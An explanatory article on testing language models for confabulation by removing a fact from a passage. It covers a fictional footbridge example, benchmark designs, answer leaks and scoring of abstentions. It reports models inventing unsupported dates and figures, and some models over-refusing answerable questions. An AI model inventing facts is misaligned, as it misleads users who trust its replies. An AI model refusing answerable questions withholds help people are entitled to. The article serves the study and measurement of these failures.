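# Confabulation when the answer has been removed from the context

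## What the test asks of a model

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer questions about a text that comes with the question. Sometimes the text lacks the fact in question, and the model supplies one anyway. Researchers study this failure by taking a detailed passage, deleting one fact from it and asking for that fact. Take a passage about a bridge that does not exist:

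> Edith Marlow designed the Calder Street footbridge, a steel span 64 metres long. The firm of Harrow and Pike built it to replace the penny ferry, which had carried mill workers across the river. Work on the bridge began in 1929. It opened on 12 May 1931.

The tester deletes the last sentence, which says when the bridge opened, then gives the model the rest and asks for that date. The remaining text is an answer-removed passage, which keeps its other details but no longer states or implies the fact asked for. Testers have several ways of making such passages, and some leave traces of the answer. The intact passage, which still includes the date, serves as a control, because without it a model that declined every question would appear to perform perfectly.

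A model might reply, "The passage gives 1929 as the year work began, but it does not give an opening date." This is an abstention, a reply that gives no specific answer and says that the information is missing or unknown. It is correct here, but would be an over-refusal on the intact passage, which includes the opening date.

The model might also reply, "The Calder Street footbridge opened on 3 September 1931." The date is plausible because two years is a reasonable time to build a small bridge, but the remaining sentences don't support the day, month or year. This reply is a confabulation, a specific factual statement that the model presents as true though neither the text nor reliable knowledge supports it.

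A model may also say that the answer is missing and then guess, as in "The passage does not give the date, but the bridge probably opened in 1930." Such a reply is hard to classify. For example, *EnterpriseRAG* (2026), a benchmark on faulty document search in companies, instructs scorers to accept any reply that indicates an inability to answer and to reject any attempt to guess from the context or from the model's own knowledge, so this reply meets the criteria for both acceptance and rejection.

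### Unsupported and untrue

A statement can conflict with the world or lack support in the text, and often only one of these is true. Suppose the model had replied "12 May 1931" by luck. The date would match the deleted sentence, but nothing in the text the model received would support it. If the writer of the passage had got the starting year wrong, a model that repeated "1929" would be faithful to its text but mistaken about the bridge.

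Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, base a classification on this difference. They use "factuality" for agreement with the world, which can be checked only against an outside authority, and "hallucination" for output that is inconsistent with what the model had access to in training or in the text supplied with the question. They divide hallucinations into "intrinsic" ones, which contradict the supplied text or lack support in it, and "extrinsic" ones, which are inconsistent with the training data and which the supplied text can neither support nor refute. The invented September date is hard to classify because it could be intrinsic, since the passage does not support it, or extrinsic, since the passage does not refute it either. For the footbridge test, the classification matters less than whether the passage supports the answer.

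The generative AI volume of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US standards institute NIST, defines confabulation more broadly. Its definition covers confidently presented false content, as well as output that diverges from the prompt or contradicts the model's earlier statements. A garbled summary of an intact passage would count under that definition, but not as the kind of failure the footbridge test measures, where the fact is absent from the context.

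### How a reply comes about

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model uses all the text so far to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks a token, usually partly at random, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

That calculation draws on two sources. One is the context, which is all the text the model receives with the question, such as passages, retrieved documents and earlier conversation. The other is model memory, which is what the model learned in training and can produce without any context. Model memory is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed while the model answers.

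Suppose a reply to the footbridge question begins "The Calder Street footbridge opened on". If the model has the intact passage, nearly all the probability for the next token should fall on "12", because the date is in the context. If the sentence with the date has been removed, the context still contains 1929, and the model has still learned that a day, a month and a year usually follow "opened on". The probability is now spread thinly across many dates, but the software still picks one. The finished sentence looks exactly like one copied from a source. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* that language models lack robust tracking of where their statements come from.

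The reply could also have begun "The passage does not", and an abstention would have followed just as naturally. Token-by-token prediction therefore makes a confabulated date possible but not inevitable. NIST fairly calls confabulation a natural result of how generative models work, but the same mechanism also produces the correct date and the abstention. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes one set of conditions in which five models gave 5,760 replies to questions about absent facts and invented no answers.

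The definition of confabulation mentions reliable knowledge because a model may already know the answer. If the passage had been about the Eiffel Tower, a model could have given the right opening year from memory after the sentence was deleted. It would have invented nothing, though going outside the text might still be a fault, depending on the instructions. A fictional bridge avoids this complication because no reliable knowledge of it exists.

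### Where the word comes from

People usually call a language model's invented output "hallucination". Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that in psychiatry a hallucination is a sensory experience without an external stimulus, and language models have no sensory experiences. They prefer "confabulation", the production of a false memory with no intent to deceive, though they concede that the word is less familiar and less evocative. *Confabulation* (2024), a paper on the possible value of such output, adds that the term is more considerate of people with mental illness, but acknowledges that both words are analogies from psychiatry that liken language models to people.

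According to *Confabulations (I)* (Lorente-Rovira, Berrios and colleagues, 2011), the Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff described patients who made false statements they believed were correct, which he called "pseudo-reminiscences"; Bonhoeffer, Wernicke, Pick and Kraepelin later wrote about confabulation. In 1901 Bonhoeffer distinguished a "confabulation of embarrassment", which *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* describes as an apparent invention to make up for a gap in memory.

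Some clinical cases resemble the footbridge example. *Stranger than Fiction*, a paper on everyday confabulation, describes Henry, a man with frontal brain damage. He correctly reports that he is married and has four children. Asked how long he has been married, he answers "4 months", when it has been 30 years. Asked how he can have four children after four months, he says they are adopted, which is also false. Henry gets the surrounding facts right but invents the missing figure, and the adoption story makes that figure consistent with his having four children.

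Clinicians call this kind of error "provoked" because a question prompts it. The medical reference work StatPearls gives the example of a patient who names the wrong person as the forty-fourth US president when they could have said "I don't know". The Confabulation Battery, a neuropsychological test with a similar design, includes "Don't Know" items, which a healthy person would be expected to admit they can't answer. *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* (Kopelman, 2023) describes a 61-year-old patient who answered one of these items by saying that Marilyn Monroe's father had been a chauffeur.

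Probably only the outward behaviour of human confabulation carries over to machines. De Boer and colleagues see the likeness in gap-filling and coherence, but they stress that the mechanisms are fundamentally different, because a language model has no memory of life events and no conscious belief in what it produces. *Hallucinations in LLMs*, a survey by Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), likewise offers the parallel only as an explanatory analogy. Even in people, a gap in memory does not fully explain confabulation. Lorente-Rovira and colleagues note that patients with Korsakoff syndrome tend to stop confabulating while their severe amnesia persists.

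In AI research, the word has two further technical meanings. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses "confabulation" only for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that initializes the random selection of tokens. For example, a model given identical instructions might sometimes name the correct target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes a wrong one. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses the word for an error that persists whatever anyone changes while the model is running. A model that gave 3 September 1931 on every run would be confabulating under the second definition but not the first. The footbridge test counts any date as confabulation, whether or not it changes between runs, because the passage doesn't support one. Readers who compare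 figures from different papers need to check which meaning each paper uses.

### Three tests that resemble it

A closed-book question comes with no supporting text, so a model must answer from memory. Bang and colleagues generate 5,000 such questions at a time from Wikipedia pages, for example "Who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951?" They assume that Wikipedia was in the models' training data, so they count an abstention as a "false refusal". When a passage is supplied with the answer removed, abstention is the desired response. Among the 2024 models in their study, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declined about 83% of the Wikipedia questions and GPT-4o about 4%, though about 45% of GPT-4o's answers were wrong. These results measure a model's recall and its ability to judge when that recall is reliable, but not whether it detects that a supplied passage lacks the answer.

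The same benchmark includes questions about animals and brands that do not exist. These are closer to the footbridge case, since the subject is fictional and the right reply is to decline. But they come without a passage, so the model has no surrounding detail that might make the question seem answerable.

A false-premise question assumes something untrue. For example, a model with the intact passage might be asked, "Who cut the ribbon when the Calder Street footbridge opened in 1925?" According to the passage, work only started in 1929, so a good reply first corrects the date. De Boer and colleagues mention the classic question of how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. People and models may answer "two" and overlook that the man in the story was Noah. By contrast, the test's question about when the footbridge opened assumes nothing false. The bridge did open, but the passage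 no longer contains the date. *Prompt Design at Scale* uses separate probes for absent facts and false premises, with good reason. A model that notices contradictions can still miss an omission, because an omission leaves nothing in the passage to contradict.

Testers can also replace the answer instead of deleting it. They might take a passage that says the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 and change the year to 1925. The model's answer then shows whether it follows the passage (1925) or its memory (1889) when the two conflict. In the answer-removed passage, neither source contains the date, so the test shows only whether the model will admit that it doesn't know.

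### Where the situation arises in practice

Models can also face this situation without anyone deleting a sentence. The most common setting is probably retrieval-augmented generation, where software searches a collection of documents and gives the model the passages it finds, along with the question. If the search returns a page on the construction of the footbridge but misses the page on its opening, the model receives much the same text as in the test. Researchers use the term "insufficient context" for context from which no definite answer to the question can be derived. The gap is hard to see because the returned page is still on the right subject and full of names and figures.

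A model searching the context often finds only part of the answer. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) studied three-part questions where the reference material covered only some of the parts, and scored each part separately. Without an explicit instruction to stay within the material, the two models in this small pilot filled most of the gaps from their own knowledge. Such a reply presents supported and unsupported statements in the same tone, so someone who checks the first sentence against the source and finds it correct may well trust the rest.

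Incomplete records produce the same gap without any search. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) used test inputs of this kind, including a customer-support ticket for a phone call that nobody had transcribed and a social-media post that showed 12,400 likes but none of the replies. The model then had to fill in a form with fields such as the sentiment of the missing replies. A truncated file can do as much harm. For example, an upload limit that cuts off the end of a contract may remove the signing date but leave the parties, sums and clauses.

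Lamba and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-3, a 2020 model, received incomplete clinical prompts and wrote fluent prescriptions with no basis. NIST gives the example of a confabulated summary of patient records that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis or treatment. A doctor who reads "no known allergies" in such a summary cannot tell from the sentence whether the record contained that statement or had nothing on allergies.

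## Removing the answer from a passage

The footbridge test needs two versions of a passage, ideally identical except that only one gives the opening date. A tester can produce them in six steps.

1. Choose a passage and a question that it answers.
2. Find every span of text that states or implies the answer. In the footbridge passage the obvious one is "It opened on 12 May 1931", but a photo caption or a sentence about an anniversary could give the date too.
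3. Delete or rewrite those spans.
4. Repair the prose, so that no pronoun or phrase such as "the same day" refers to something that has gone.
5. Check that no answer remains, preferably with a reader who has not seen the original.
6. Keep the intact passage as the control, and ask the same question about both.

Most problems arise in steps 2 and 5. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022), in *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, studied programs that read a claim and some evidence, then decide whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is not enough. They deleted sentences or phrases from Wikipedia evidence and asked annotators whether the rest was still enough to judge the claim. It was not enough in 2,225 of 3,000 cases. In 692 cases the deleted words had no bearing on the claim, and in 83 the remaining text repeated the information. These proportions would not hold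 for deletions in general, because the researchers chose cases by whether three fact-checking models agreed about them. Whole-sentence deletions accounted for 67 of the 83 repeats but only 1,200 of the 3,000 cases, probably because longer evidence has more room for repetition. Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, analysed 53 language puzzles and found 7 with so much redundancy that no single deletion removed the answer.

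### Five ways to take the fact away

Deleting a sentence is only one way to make the fact unavailable. The table shows five variants and the ability that each one tests.

| Variant | Footbridge version | What the model has to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a sentence | The passage ends at "Work on the bridge began in 1929." | An unmarked omission |
| Blanking a span | "It opened on [blank]." | A marked gap |
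| Rewriting with a model | "It opened to a large crowd, and the ferry closed soon afterwards." | An omission in text that covers the event |
| Withholding a document | The search finds a page on the construction but not the page on the opening. | Search results that miss the point |
| Writing a new question | The passage is intact, and the question is when the penny ferry began to run. | Dates that belong to something else |

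**Deletion** gives the cleanest comparison because the two passages differ only in the missing words. Atanasova and colleagues preferred it to replacement because a new word could itself influence the model. They used a parser, a program that analyses grammar, to find parts that a sentence can lose and still read naturally, such as prepositional phrases, modifiers and subordinate clauses. They might remove the day, the year, or the day and month together from a full date. Their three models, all older than today's chatbots, recognized that evidence was insufficient in 63% of cases when part of a date was missing, but in only 21% when an adverbial modifier was missing. A test that removes only dates may therefore overstate how well a model detects missing evidence.

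**Blanking** is easier to do, and the result resembles a redacted record or a half-completed form. But the blank shows that something is missing, so a model that abstains when it reads "It opened on [blank]" may still invent a date when the whole sentence is removed.

**Rewriting** suits longer passages, where a deletion would leave a gap in the text. Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025) used it for the "unanswerable" part of their benchmark, *FaithEval*. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, passages from ten existing datasets, each with its question and answer. They instructed it to go through each passage sentence by sentence, remove any sentence that mentioned the answer, and leave the rest unchanged. It could add a replacement only where the text would otherwise lose coherence, and it had to explain briefly why the answer was now unknown. A separate model then checked the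 result, and three crowd workers judged each item by majority vote, with over 98% agreement. About 2,400 items remained.

In one of these items, the question is whether more Dallas commuters carpooled or took public transport in 2009. The rewritten passage gives both shares, 12.8% and 3.5%, but for 2015, so the expected reply is "unknown". A reader could still reasonably guess carpooling, because the gap is large and there are only two choices.

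Ming and colleagues told 18 chat models, all released by September 2024, to use only the passage and to reply "unknown" if it lacked the information. Every model scored lower on the rewritten passages than on the originals, with drops of 13.6 to 68.4 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with "unknown" in 62% of its replies, followed by GPT-4o with 60%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo had 13%. Phi-3-medium, a smaller Microsoft model, scored 75.8% on the originals and 7.4% on the rewritten passages. Part of that drop was due to wording, since its score rose to 25% when the researchers also accepted phrases such as "no information".

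These results are too old to describe current models. They are also not confabulation rates, because only "unknown" or an equivalent counts as correct, so a right answer from the model's memory is marked wrong along with an invented one. Abstention varied widely with the source material. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 83% of the items from BioASQ, a biomedical dataset, but every model abstained on fewer than 25% of those from SearchQA, whose passages come from a search engine.

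**Withholding** a document comes closest to the failures of retrieval-augmented generation. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) gave search agents (models that can run their own searches) an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. They ran each question twice, once with the full index and once with a "hole" in it. To make the hole, a filter removed every passage from the articles known to hold the answer, plus any other passage that contained the answer's wording. The search tool still returned its usual number of passages, so the deletion did not show up as a shorter list. The researchers also discarded any question whose answer still appeared in the top 50 search results after those articles were removed.

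*MuninAI* (2026), a paper on an AI system for research groups, describes a similar arrangement on a smaller scale. Its developers run 50 questions against a collection of papers, then against a "shadow" copy without the 49 papers that contain the answers. Before every run, they check that each of these papers is in the original and absent from the copy, because any paper left in the copy would make a question answerable again. Either design gives the tester less control over what the model reads than editing a single passage does, because the search may return closely related text that lacks the answer in one case and barely relevant text in the next.

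**Writing a new question** leaves the passage unchanged. The best-known example is SQuAD 2.0 (Stanford Question Answering Dataset). Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, paid crowd workers to write 53,775 questions that the accompanying paragraphs did not answer. Each question had to be relevant to its paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a "plausible answer", meaning a wrong answer of the right type. For example, one paragraph mentions an unnamed 1937 treaty on whaling and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked for the name of the treaty, and the plausible answer is the Act. For both people and programs, roughly half of the wrong answers to the unanswerable questions matched the plausible answer exactly.

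The best of the three programs tested scored 66.3 on F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer that runs from 0 to 100. People scored 89.5, and a program that always abstained would have scored 48.9. Yet SQuAD 2.0 only partly measures what the footbridge test does. When Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 of the questions meant to be unanswerable, they found that 7 could be answered. Another 69 reversed, swapped or added a condition, for example by asking about a fourth climate report when the paragraph gave a figure from the third. Only 24 asked for something that the paragraph simply left out. The new questions also have no intact passage to serve as a control, because no version of the paragraph answers them.

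### When context is insufficient

For step 5, the tester needs a rule for deciding that no answer remains. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) offers a formal one. A context is sufficient for a question if and only if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in the context. Otherwise it is insufficient, because its information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory.

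Joren and colleagues use "plausible" more strictly than Rajpurkar and colleagues do in SQuAD 2.0. In the SQuAD 2.0 sense, 1929 would be a plausible answer to the question of when the footbridge opened, simply because it is a date in the passage. Joren and colleagues would not count it, because they require the context to contain everything needed for a definitive answer, and the passage gives 1929 as the year work started.

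Under this definition, a context is sufficient if it supports an answer, even a wrong one. A passage that wrongly dated the opening to 1935 would still be sufficient. This makes the definition more useful to a tester than a check for the deleted date. Suppose the tester removes "12 May 1931" but overlooks a caption that reads "Opening day, June 1932". A search for the original date would find no match, but the passage still answers the question, so a model that repeats the caption is not confabulating.

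Some questions require several facts. Joren and colleagues let a reader combine facts in the context but not assume missing links. For example, the fact that Bob's mother was born in New York does not establish where Bob was born. If the context also includes the facts that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York, a reader can conclude that Bob was born there.

Ambiguity can lie in the question or in the context. Suppose the question is what sport Mia plays, and the context describes one Mia in New York who plays basketball and another in California who plays volleyball. Joren and colleagues count this context as sufficient because it distinguishes the two women and gives an answer for each. But "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, since there is also a Paris in Texas. The context becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali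 took a train from Paris to Marseille.

Applying these rules by hand is slow, so Joren and colleagues built an automatic rater from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024. The rater receives the question and the context but no reference answer. It is instructed to list the smaller questions that would lead to an answer, including any hidden assumptions and arithmetic, then answer each one, and finally label the context as sufficient or insufficient. The prompt includes one worked example.

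On 115 cases that people had labelled, the rater was right 93% of the time, compared with 87% without the worked example. A plain search for the correct answer's wording was right 81% of the time. The researchers had made the cases difficult on purpose, often by using contexts that mentioned the subject of the question but did not answer it. The rater made 8 mistakes, and since its precision and recall were equal, 4 of them must have been sufficient contexts that it labelled insufficient. This is the more serious error for a tester because it lets a passage that still contains an answer into the test. Given these errors and the small number of cases, it is still worth having a person check at least a sample.

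### Answers that survive in the text

An answer leak is a route by which a model can still reach the removed answer, through another sentence, an inference or model memory. Suppose the footbridge passage had read:

> Work on the bridge began in 1929 and took two years. It opened on 12 May 1931.

If the tester deletes only the second sentence, a model can still get 1931 by adding two years to 1929, and a scorer would be wrong to count that reply as a confabulation. "3 September 1931" would still be an invention, because the day and month are gone. The year is also slightly uncertain, since two years of work that began in December 1929 could have ended in early 1932. To avoid such disputes, the tester should also delete "and took two years".

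Other leaks reveal the whole date. The sentence "The ferry made its last crossing on 11 May 1931, the day before the bridge opened" reveals it without containing the words "12 May 1931", so a search for those words would miss it. Chandradevan and colleagues' filter has this weakness, although removing the entire source article makes such a sentence less likely. GPT-4o's instructions in *FaithEval* also dealt with sentences that mention the answer, so the later checks had to catch any answer that could be inferred by combining sentences.

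A tester who generates the text from a known structure, which ordinary prose lacks, can ensure that the removed answer can't be inferred from what remains. Majmudar and Filatova describe TreeCut, a set of artificial arithmetic problems in which each quantity depends on others in a tree. Cutting one link on the only path to the answer makes the problem provably unsolvable.

For ordinary prose, a model's own probabilities may help. The idea is to measure how much more likely the removed answer becomes when the model has the passage:

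> gain = (1/n) × [log P(answer | question, passage) − log P(answer | question)]

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer, and P is the probability that the model assigns to it. A large gain from an answer-removed passage would suggest that something in the text still points to the answer. Han, Li and colleagues (2026) developed this measure in *InfoMem* to train models that take notes on long documents, but one of their experiments comes close to a leak check. They took SQuAD passages, had a model write two copies of each with the critical fact replaced, and ranked the three versions by gain. This gave a mean reciprocal rank of 0.977, where 1 means the original passage always comes first and about 0.61 is expected from a random order. Three measures of text similarity scored between 0.71 and 0.73.

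So a passage that has lost its answer can have almost the same similarity score as the intact one, and gain separates the two much better. But Han and colleagues replaced facts instead of deleting them, and a tester would have to decide how much gain is too much. Even a passage with the answer fully removed raises the probability of the right date a little, because a bridge begun in 1929 is more likely to have opened in 1931 than in 1831.

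### Answers from model memory

A passage with no trace of the answer can still be a poor test if the model can recall the fact from training. In the experiment with holes in the search index, using the ordinary search tool, Claude Opus 5.5, a model that Anthropic released in September 2026, correctly answered about 41% of the questions whose documents were missing. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, correctly answered 3% to 4%. The questions therefore measured mostly guessing in Qwen3-8B and a good deal of recall in Claude Opus 5.5, so comparing how often the two abstained would mean little on its own.

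Asking each question closed-book first and dropping those that the model gets right helps but is not enough. Joren and colleagues found that models still gave correct answers from insufficient context after such filtering. One reason is that a model can combine partial information from the passage with what it remembers. In one of their examples, the question is which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The context lists the film's actresses, and a model that remembers the cast of the series can identify the actress and her role. Without the list, it might not have known which actress the question meant.

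A fictional subject removes the problem more thoroughly, which is why the bridge on Calder Street is invented. *MuninAI* includes a set of questions about research papers that were never written. Any DOI (a publication's permanent identifier) that the system returns for one of these papers is fabricated, so a program can count the fabrications without a human judge. The tester should still search for the invented names, in case a real Calder Street has a footbridge. Renaming a real subject is easier but less effective, because the details may identify it. A model would probably recognize a 330-metre iron tower built for the Paris exhibition of 1889 under any name.

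Testers can use real passages if the facts in them are newer than the model's training data, such as a news report on a bridge that opened last month. The tester has to know when the training data ends, and the passages become unsuitable for newer models that have learned the same facts. Some recent facts can also be predicted from older ones. If the council announced the bridge's opening date two years in advance, the model may have learned it from the announcement. A model with web access can look the date up.

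Lucky guesses are harder to rule out when a question has few possible answers. Joren and colleagues list yes-or-no questions and choices between two named options among the cases where a model can be right without sufficient context. For the footbridge, asking for the full date is safer than asking for the year, since anyone who knows that work began in 1929 could guess the year within a few tries.

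### Signs that something is missing

If the passage still reveals the answer, the test is unfair to a model that answers, but a clumsy deletion makes it too easy to abstain. Suppose the original passage is "The mayor opened the bridge on 12 May 1931, and the ferry stopped running the same day." If the tester cuts only the first half, the model reads, "The ferry stopped running the same day." It may abstain because the text is visibly damaged, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle a passage that reads smoothly but lacks the date.

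Rewriting repairs such damage but can leave another trace, because only the answer-removed passages then have the style of the model that rewrote them. The tester can have the same model rewrite the controls too, with instructions to keep the answer. If deletion shortens the answer-removed passages, the tester can delete something irrelevant from the controls. The fact-checking study included 692 irrelevant deletions. The right response to those texts was still to judge the claim, so a model that abstained whenever text had been cut would have got them wrong.

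The wording of a question can also reveal that its answer is missing. In SQuAD 2.0, according to *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* (2020), 85% of the questions that contain "n't" and 89% of those that contain "never" are unanswerable. A model trained on the dataset may have learned only that these words signal a missing answer, which would explain why it seemed to handle negation well. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) reports that a model given only the questions could tell answerable from unanswerable ones 63% of the time. With the paragraph as well, accuracy rose to almost 95%.

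Even that higher figure may partly reflect a shortcut. *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension* (2023) argues that models trained on SQuAD 2.0 find the sentence that shares the most words with the question and judge from that sentence alone. When the researchers exploited this habit with misleading negations, the models wrongly declined many answerable questions, and their scores fell by almost 60 F1 points. These findings concern models trained on the dataset itself. A chatbot that has never seen a tester's passages cannot have learned their quirks, but the same risk arises when a developer trains a model on answer-removed passages and then tests it on similar ones.

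What remains in the passage also matters. Rajpurkar and colleagues compared their hand-written questions with two automatic methods, one that paired a question with another paragraph from the same article and one that swapped words by rule. The best score on SQuAD 2.0 was 15.4 F1 points below the best score on either automatic set. They also cite an earlier dataset in which 65% of the unanswerable examples contained nothing of the right type to be an answer. This is a reason to leave "1929" in the footbridge passage. If the tester removed every date, a model could abstain just because the passage had no dates, without having to check what a date referred to.

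## Scoring answers, abstentions and guesses

The tester asks the question with each version of the passage and classifies the replies. Replies to an answer-removed passage fall into five types. One is an answer from memory, such as giving the year the Eiffel Tower opened when that year has been removed from the passage.

| Reply | Example | How it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention | "The passage does not give an opening date." | Correct |
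| Confabulation | "It opened on 3 September 1931." | Error |
| Correct answer from memory | "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889." | Depends on the instructions |
| Labelled estimate | "The passage does not give the date. Work began in 1929 and a small bridge takes about two years, so I would estimate 1931." | Separate category |
| Hedge and bare guess | "I'm not certain, but it opened on 3 September 1931." | Confabulation if wrong |

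A labelled estimate and a hedged guess both express doubt, but only the estimate lets the reader see that the passage lacks the date and judge whether two years is reasonable. The hedged guess gives an invented day and month with no sign that the passage lacks them. A reply that admits the gap but adds that the bridge "probably opened in 1930" is closer to a bare guess, because it gives no basis for the year. Other testers may be more lenient, which is a good reason to report hedged guesses separately so that readers can regroup them.

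### Three rates and a worked example

The main measures are:

> confabulation rate = unsupported, incorrect specific answers on removed passages ÷ all removed passages
>
> over-refusal rate = abstentions on intact passages ÷ all intact passages
>
> difference = abstention rate on removed passages − abstention rate on intact passages

The difference is 1 for a model that always abstains when the answer is missing and never abstains when it is present. It is 0 for a model that abstains on every question or on none.

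Suppose a tester has 100 intact passages and 100 passages with the answer removed and not leaked elsewhere in the text. Model A abstains on 90 of the passages without the answer and 30 of the intact ones. Model B abstains on 70 of the passages without the answer and 2 of the intact ones. When either model doesn't abstain on a passage without the answer, it gives a wrong date.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
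|---|---|---|
| Confabulation rate | 10% | 30% |
| Over-refusal rate | 30% | 2% |
| Difference | 0.60 | 0.68 |

Model B separates the two cases better, although it answers three times as often as model A when it should abstain. Some of model A's 90 correct abstentions come from a general tendency to abstain, which also leads it to abstain on 30 questions that it could have answered. In a real test, 100 passages of each kind would be too few to rank these models. If the replies are independent, the standard error of the 0.08 gap is about 0.07, so chance alone could easily produce it.

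The difference treats both errors as equally bad, which may not suit the user. Model A makes 20 fewer confabulations than model B but 28 more over-refusals, so it is better if a confabulation does more than 1.4 times as much harm as an over-refusal. This assumes that half of all questions lack an answer. If only one in ten does, model A's extra over-refusals become more frequent, and a confabulation would have to do more than 12.6 times as much harm for model A to be better. When developers use such scores in training, they reward the model for weighting the errors equally.

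Other measures can rank the two models differently. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions, uses recall and precision. Recall is the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains, and precision is the share of its abstentions that were appropriate. Model A has a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.75, while model B has 0.70 and 0.97. Their F1 scores, which combine the two measures, are almost equal at 0.82 and 0.81. Kirichenko and colleagues focus on recall because most of the models they tested, from 2024 and early 2025, rarely abstained without reason. For models A and B, recall alone would leave out the 30 over-refusals.

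Published rates with similar names may also have different denominators. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a benchmark on memory in health-care assistants, defines its "hallucination rate" as the share of incorrect replies that are not refusals. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, invents 8 answers and declines 2, while another answers 40 correctly, invents 30 and declines 30. Their hallucination rates would be 80% (8 of 10) and 50% (30 of 60), although the model with the lower rate invented almost four times as many answers.

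A single run can also mislead, because replies vary from run to run. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 128 matched pairs of questions in each test set, with three replies generated for every question. It reports abstention and over-abstention side by side, each with a mean and standard deviation across the runs.

### Why the control matters

A count of abstentions can be misleading without intact versions for comparison, as with the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad puzzles that Majmudar and Filatova studied. Each puzzle gives examples in an unfamiliar language with English translations, and the solver must work out the rules and translate new phrases. In a puzzle on Pali, a dead language related to Sanskrit, only one of the six examples contains *hoti*, meaning "is". Without that example, two questions depend on a word that the solver has never seen.

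For each of 53 puzzles, the researchers made one version without a randomly chosen example and another without the example that the most questions depended on. A question depended on an example if it needed a word that appeared in no other example. They gave the originals and the 106 altered puzzles to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, with one attempt at each. They told the models to use only the information in the puzzle and to output "N/A" for any question that could not be solved.

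The table shows how many of the 53 puzzles in each version a model abstained on or produced no output for. The last column covers both kinds of deletion, but only for puzzles that the model had answered in their original form.

| Model | Original | Random deletion | Targeted deletion | New abstentions after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
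| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 15 | 15 | 21 |

GPT-5.4 abstained on two altered puzzles. Both were versions of the same original puzzle, and it had abstained on that one too, so the deletion did not cause either abstention. A tester who had not run the original might have credited the model with detecting two gaps.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 abstained on 30 altered puzzles, far more than the other models, and it had answered the original version of 21 of these. Even 21 probably overstates its sensitivity to missing information. Ten of these new abstentions followed random deletions, even though those often removed something redundant, and 11 followed targeted ones. The model also switched from abstaining to answering. It abstained on 13 originals but answered 8 of those puzzles after the random deletion and 9 after the targeted one. For each kind of deletion, it therefore abstained on only 2 more puzzles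 out of 53 than it did with the originals, a difference of 0.04 in the abstention rate. Much of the switching may be ordinary variation between runs.

These counts are coarse because they cover whole puzzles, and a deletion usually leaves most of a puzzle's questions answerable. A solver can also sometimes work out a missing word from related forms. GPT-5.4's lack of new abstentions therefore shouldn't be counted as 106 failures.

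The models also continued to give correct answers. With abstentions counted as zero, Gemini 3 Flash's average score fell from 0.73 on the originals to 0.66 after targeted deletion, and the other two models' scores fell by about 0.02. When the researchers removed all the examples, Gemini 3 Flash never abstained and still scored 0.27. In a separate task, the model compared each altered puzzle with the original and its answers, and judged whether those answers still held. On 21 puzzles, it scored at least as well on a version it had judged unsolvable as on the original.

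Majmudar and Filatova suggest that the models may have seen the published puzzles in training or inferred missing forms from general knowledge of languages, but their experiment cannot separate these explanations. Either way, a tester who counted every failure to abstain as a confabulation would mislabel some correct answers.

### Correct answers from memory

Whether a correct answer from memory is a fault depends on what the user needs. Suppose the Eiffel Tower passage comes from a draft guidebook. An editor checking whether the draft gives the opening year needs to know that it is missing, and a reply of "1889" would hide the omission. A tourist who pastes in the same page wants the year and would find an abstention unhelpful.

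The strict view treats any answer from outside the text as an error. *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* (2024) counts an answer as grounded only if it is correct and uses nothing but the supplied documents. It classes both answering questions that should be refused ("over-responsiveness") and refusing answerable ones ("excessive refusal") as forms of hallucination. *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge* (2024) gives a practical reason for strictness. A model checking a claim against a text may give the wrong verdict if it relies on a mistaken memory. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) notes that in applications that depend heavily on knowledge, users may care more about being able to trace a claim than about whether it is right.

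A model that habitually fills gaps from memory may also be unreliable, since it could be right about a famous tower but wrong about an obscure bridge.

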